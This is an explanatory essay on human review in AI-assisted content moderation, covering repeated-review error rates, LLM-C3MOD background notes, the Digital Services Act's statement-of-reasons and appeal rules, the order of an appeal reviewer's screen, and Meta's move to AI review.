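Disagreement between two moderators is a useful sign that a case needs a specialist, but most posts don't get two reviews. When they do get several, each review is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose that every review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, and that the reviews are independent. After *n* reviews:

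chance of at least one wrong removal = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk is about 10 per cent after two reviews and 90 per cent after 45. Telling later moderators that a colleague has already cleared the post would reduce it, although a colleague's verdict can anchor them just as an AI's can. A platform could instead hold back repeated flags unless something has changed, such as the caption or the rule.

### Background for a reviewer from elsewhere

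A platform won't always have a specialist for every country. LLM-C3MOD tries to supply some of the missing knowledge in written notes. GPT-4o picks out phrases in a comment that depend on Korean history, attitudes or internet culture, searches the web for them, and writes a note based on what it finds. The designers told it to give only objective background, without judging whether the comment was offensive.

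One comment in their first study called for people to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators". Two students from outside Korea marked it as offensive because of the words "root out". "Pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn, and the comment was not offensive by Korean standards. A note explaining this would give a reviewer the missing fact and leave the decision to them.

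In a test with 12 comments, three people from outside Korea were right 22 per cent of the time without notes and 61 per cent with them. Everyone judged the same comments first without the notes and then with them, so some of this large improvement may have come from having more time to think. Participants could also answer "I don't know", which probably explains why the first score is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

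GPT-4o also improved, from 67 to 92 per cent, so in this test the AI with notes was much more accurate than the people with notes. On the 28 disputed comments, the people did better. Their majority vote scored 75 per cent, while the three copies of GPT-4o scored 43, 57 and 61 per cent individually. Both samples are too small to establish who needs the notes more.

These notes are a better template for an evidence layer than the descriptions GPT-3 wrote from tweets alone, because web pages support them. A moderator should be able to open those pages, since GPT-4o could still have misread them.

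### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, hides or demotes their content, or suspends their account, according to the text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. This applies when the service acts because the content is illegal or breaks its terms.

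Much of what the statement has to contain, as the wording of *Article 17* sets out, corresponds to the moderator's layers.

| The statement must give | For the café post | The moderator's layer |
|---|---|---|
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | The post compares pensioners to seagulls | Evidence and context |
| Any use of automated means | An AI system flagged the post and a moderator confirmed the flag | Verdict |
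| The rule or law, and why the content breaks it | Rule 4 bans comparing people to animals because of their age | Rule and rationale |
| The ways to challenge the decision | A link to the complaint form | None |

Telling a user only that a post "violates the hate speech rule" doesn't explain why the post breaks it. GFF, a German civil liberties organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that an explanation must address the specific case, identify the part of the content at issue, and give enough detail for the user to appeal effectively.

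A good statement can help reviewers by producing a better complaint. If the platform tells the author it saw no sign that the joke was about a group she belongs to, she knows to mention the walking club. If it gives only the name of the rule, she may just reply that the post wasn't hateful, and the next reviewer will have nothing new to check.

The platform also needs a source for the reasons it gives users. In a 2022 case about a news report on the Taliban, Meta told the Oversight Board that its moderators did not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the violation. An AI's rationale could easily fill that gap, but it might not be the reason the moderator had. A moderator might reject the AI's point about seagulls and remove the post for a different insult. Letting moderators click to confirm the rationale or choose another reason would take them a second or two and give the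 user a more accurate statement.

Platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as machine-readable. Researchers can search the statements to see which rules a platform says it applies and how often it reports using automation.

### Does a person have to read every appeal?

Article 20 covers complaints to the platform, which users can make for at least six months after a decision. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the relevant paragraphs. If a complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it "without undue delay". It must also send the user a reasoned decision and explain how to take the dispute to an outside body.

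Under the DSA, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The wording leaves unclear how closely staff must be involved. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) considers the possibility that staff could supervise the system without examining every complaint.

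The two readings require different screens. A person who decides each appeal needs the thread and the rule. A supervisor needs samples of decided appeals, error rates for each language and rule, and a way to stop the system when those rates rise. A supervisor who sees only the rates may not notice that the AI keeps ignoring an exception, so the screen should also show some complete cases.

Moderation that combines human and machine decisions is usually called "human in the loop". *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review of research on such decisions, found that definitions of the phrase vary considerably between disciplines. The review identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful, and it treats human expertise as essential to designing and training automated systems as well as to individual decisions.

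A record that a person approved a decision is weak evidence that they could have changed it. For example, a moderator who approves the café flag without seeing the thread is only formally in the loop.

Stenzel and Kettemann (2026), in *Better Together*, argue that the Digital Services Act fails to recognise how people and machines produce moderation decisions together, and propose a code of conduct for that interaction. Such a code could specify the minimum information a reviewer's screen should show. Neither Article 17 nor the supervision rule in Article 20 does this.

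### What should the appeal reviewer see first?

There are good grounds for showing an appeal reviewer the evidence before the first decision and its reasons, even though the reviewer has to decide whether that decision was right.

The first reviewer's reasons can anchor the appeal reviewer, and they probably omit whatever the first reviewer missed. If the café post was removed because nobody considered the exception, the rationale will be about seagulls and won't mention the exception, and it will be just as convincing on appeal as it was the first time.

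Appeals also contain a higher share of wrong decisions if people with a justified grievance are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and is right about 900 of them. If users appeal 5 per cent of the correct removals and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, reviewers receive 45 appeals against correct decisions and 30 against wrong ones. The original decisions were 90 per cent accurate overall, but only 60 per cent accurate among the appeals.

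That is roughly the AI's accuracy on the hard cases in the DeepMind fact-checking study, where people did better with evidence alone than with the AI's reasoning and judgments added. The comparison isn't exact, because those people were checking facts and had no complaint from an author.

For the café post, the screen could work like this:

1. The reviewer sees the post, the thread, the whole of rule 4 and the author's complaint, in which she says that she is 74 and runs the walking club.
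2. The reviewer checks her claim against the thread and makes a provisional decision.
3. The screen reveals the first decision, the AI's rationale and any reason the first moderator recorded.
4. The reviewer makes a final decision and writes the reasoned reply.

The third step is still necessary. The first moderator may have noticed something that the second missed, such as an earlier post in which the author says she is 30. The reviewer also needs to know what the platform told the author in order to answer her complaint properly.

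This order wouldn't eliminate anchoring, because reviewers of removal appeals know the platform removed the post. The extra step would also take time. It might lead reviewers to overturn some correct decisions, as cognitive forcing seems to have led people to reject good advice in the food experiment. A platform could test the order by giving half of its appeals to reviewers who see the first decision at the start, then asking specialists to judge a sample from both halves.

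### Meta's move to AI

Meta is now giving much of the reviewing to language models. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside companies. Those companies include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta had begun deploying the systems by the time it published its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

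*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June that AI was already doing half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year. These figures are shares of tasks, not of staff as the headline suggests. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the target covers only specific content formats.

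People are supposed to keep making the most serious decisions, and Meta gives appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police as examples. A Chinese summary of the same Financial Times story, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that human reviewers usually handle users' appeals. In its announcement, Meta does not promise that a person will review an appeal about an ordinary post.

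Research shows that the cases AI leaves for people are often the most complex and distressing (HIIG, *Inside content moderation*, 2025). Suppose that 90 per cent of posts take a moderator 10 seconds and the rest take 100, for an average of 19 seconds. If AI takes over all the easy posts, the average rises to 100 seconds, and a manager who keeps a 20-second target will give moderators a fifth of the time they need. They would have no time to open the deeper layers in the cases that most require them.

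### How accurate is Meta's system?

Meta announced in March that, in early tests, its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60 per cent lower. Meta said the systems also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

By November, Meta was reporting more modest average gains, saying that the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10 per cent more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) includes this statement and reports on interviews that Meta employees gave to the Guardian.

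Those employees called the new arrangement a mess. They said the AI often misunderstands nuance, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta denied that its system was dysfunctional and pointed out that people can appeal.

The employees' complaints and Meta's average could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 80 mistakes on posts in widely used languages and 20 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 62 and 25, total mistakes fall by 13 per cent, from 100 to 87, but mistakes on posts in the other languages rise by a quarter. In its statement, Meta didn't break the figure down by language or explain who decided what counted as a mistake. The employees described problems but didn't measure how common they were.

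It is also unclear how many people are left to catch the errors. Meta's March announcement gives no number of reviewers, and a company-wide total would reveal little about any particular queue. In the Taliban case, according to the Oversight Board, two moderators wrongly found a violation, and the post then entered a queue that Meta uses to find its own mistakes. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, the Board reported, and none of them reviewed the post, so even a perfect set of layers would not have helped.

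Other platforms have relied on people much more. Park and colleagues' paper on HateBuffer cites a 2024 report in which X said human moderators were necessary for 99.75 per cent of the more than two million hate speech posts it removed. X's figure predates the current generation of models and isn't directly comparable with Meta's, which covers all kinds of review tasks.

### What can outsiders check?

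Researchers have published the designs and test results of HateBuffer, LLM-C3MOD, MoMoE and conditional delegation, but they tested these systems with students, online workers and volunteers, not professional moderators with a real queue. Google's trial of highlighted keywords is a rare case in which a company published results from moderators doing their ordinary work.

Companies that sell or run moderation systems usually describe them in less detail. Park and colleagues note in the same paper that TrustLab's ModerateAI, for example, uses AI to flag possible problems and has human moderators verify its decisions. That description doesn't include how many wrong flags the moderators catch, or whether they see the evidence before the verdict. Meta's figures have a similar gap, since they compare AI with people but don't measure how accurate the two are together.

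In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board leaders Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed Meta's March plan because it could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits based on real decisions.

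The Board has since begun an inquiry of its own. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announces research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board has early access to Meta's new system, but the access is confidential. It has invited public comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
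- how to route posts and escalate them to people
- how to let models use context without bias or invented content
- how well models handle images, video, audio and less widely used languages
- how to explain decisions and appeals to users
- how to test and audit the systems

The list covers when a post should reach a human reviewer and what the user should learn afterwards, but not what the reviewer should see in between.
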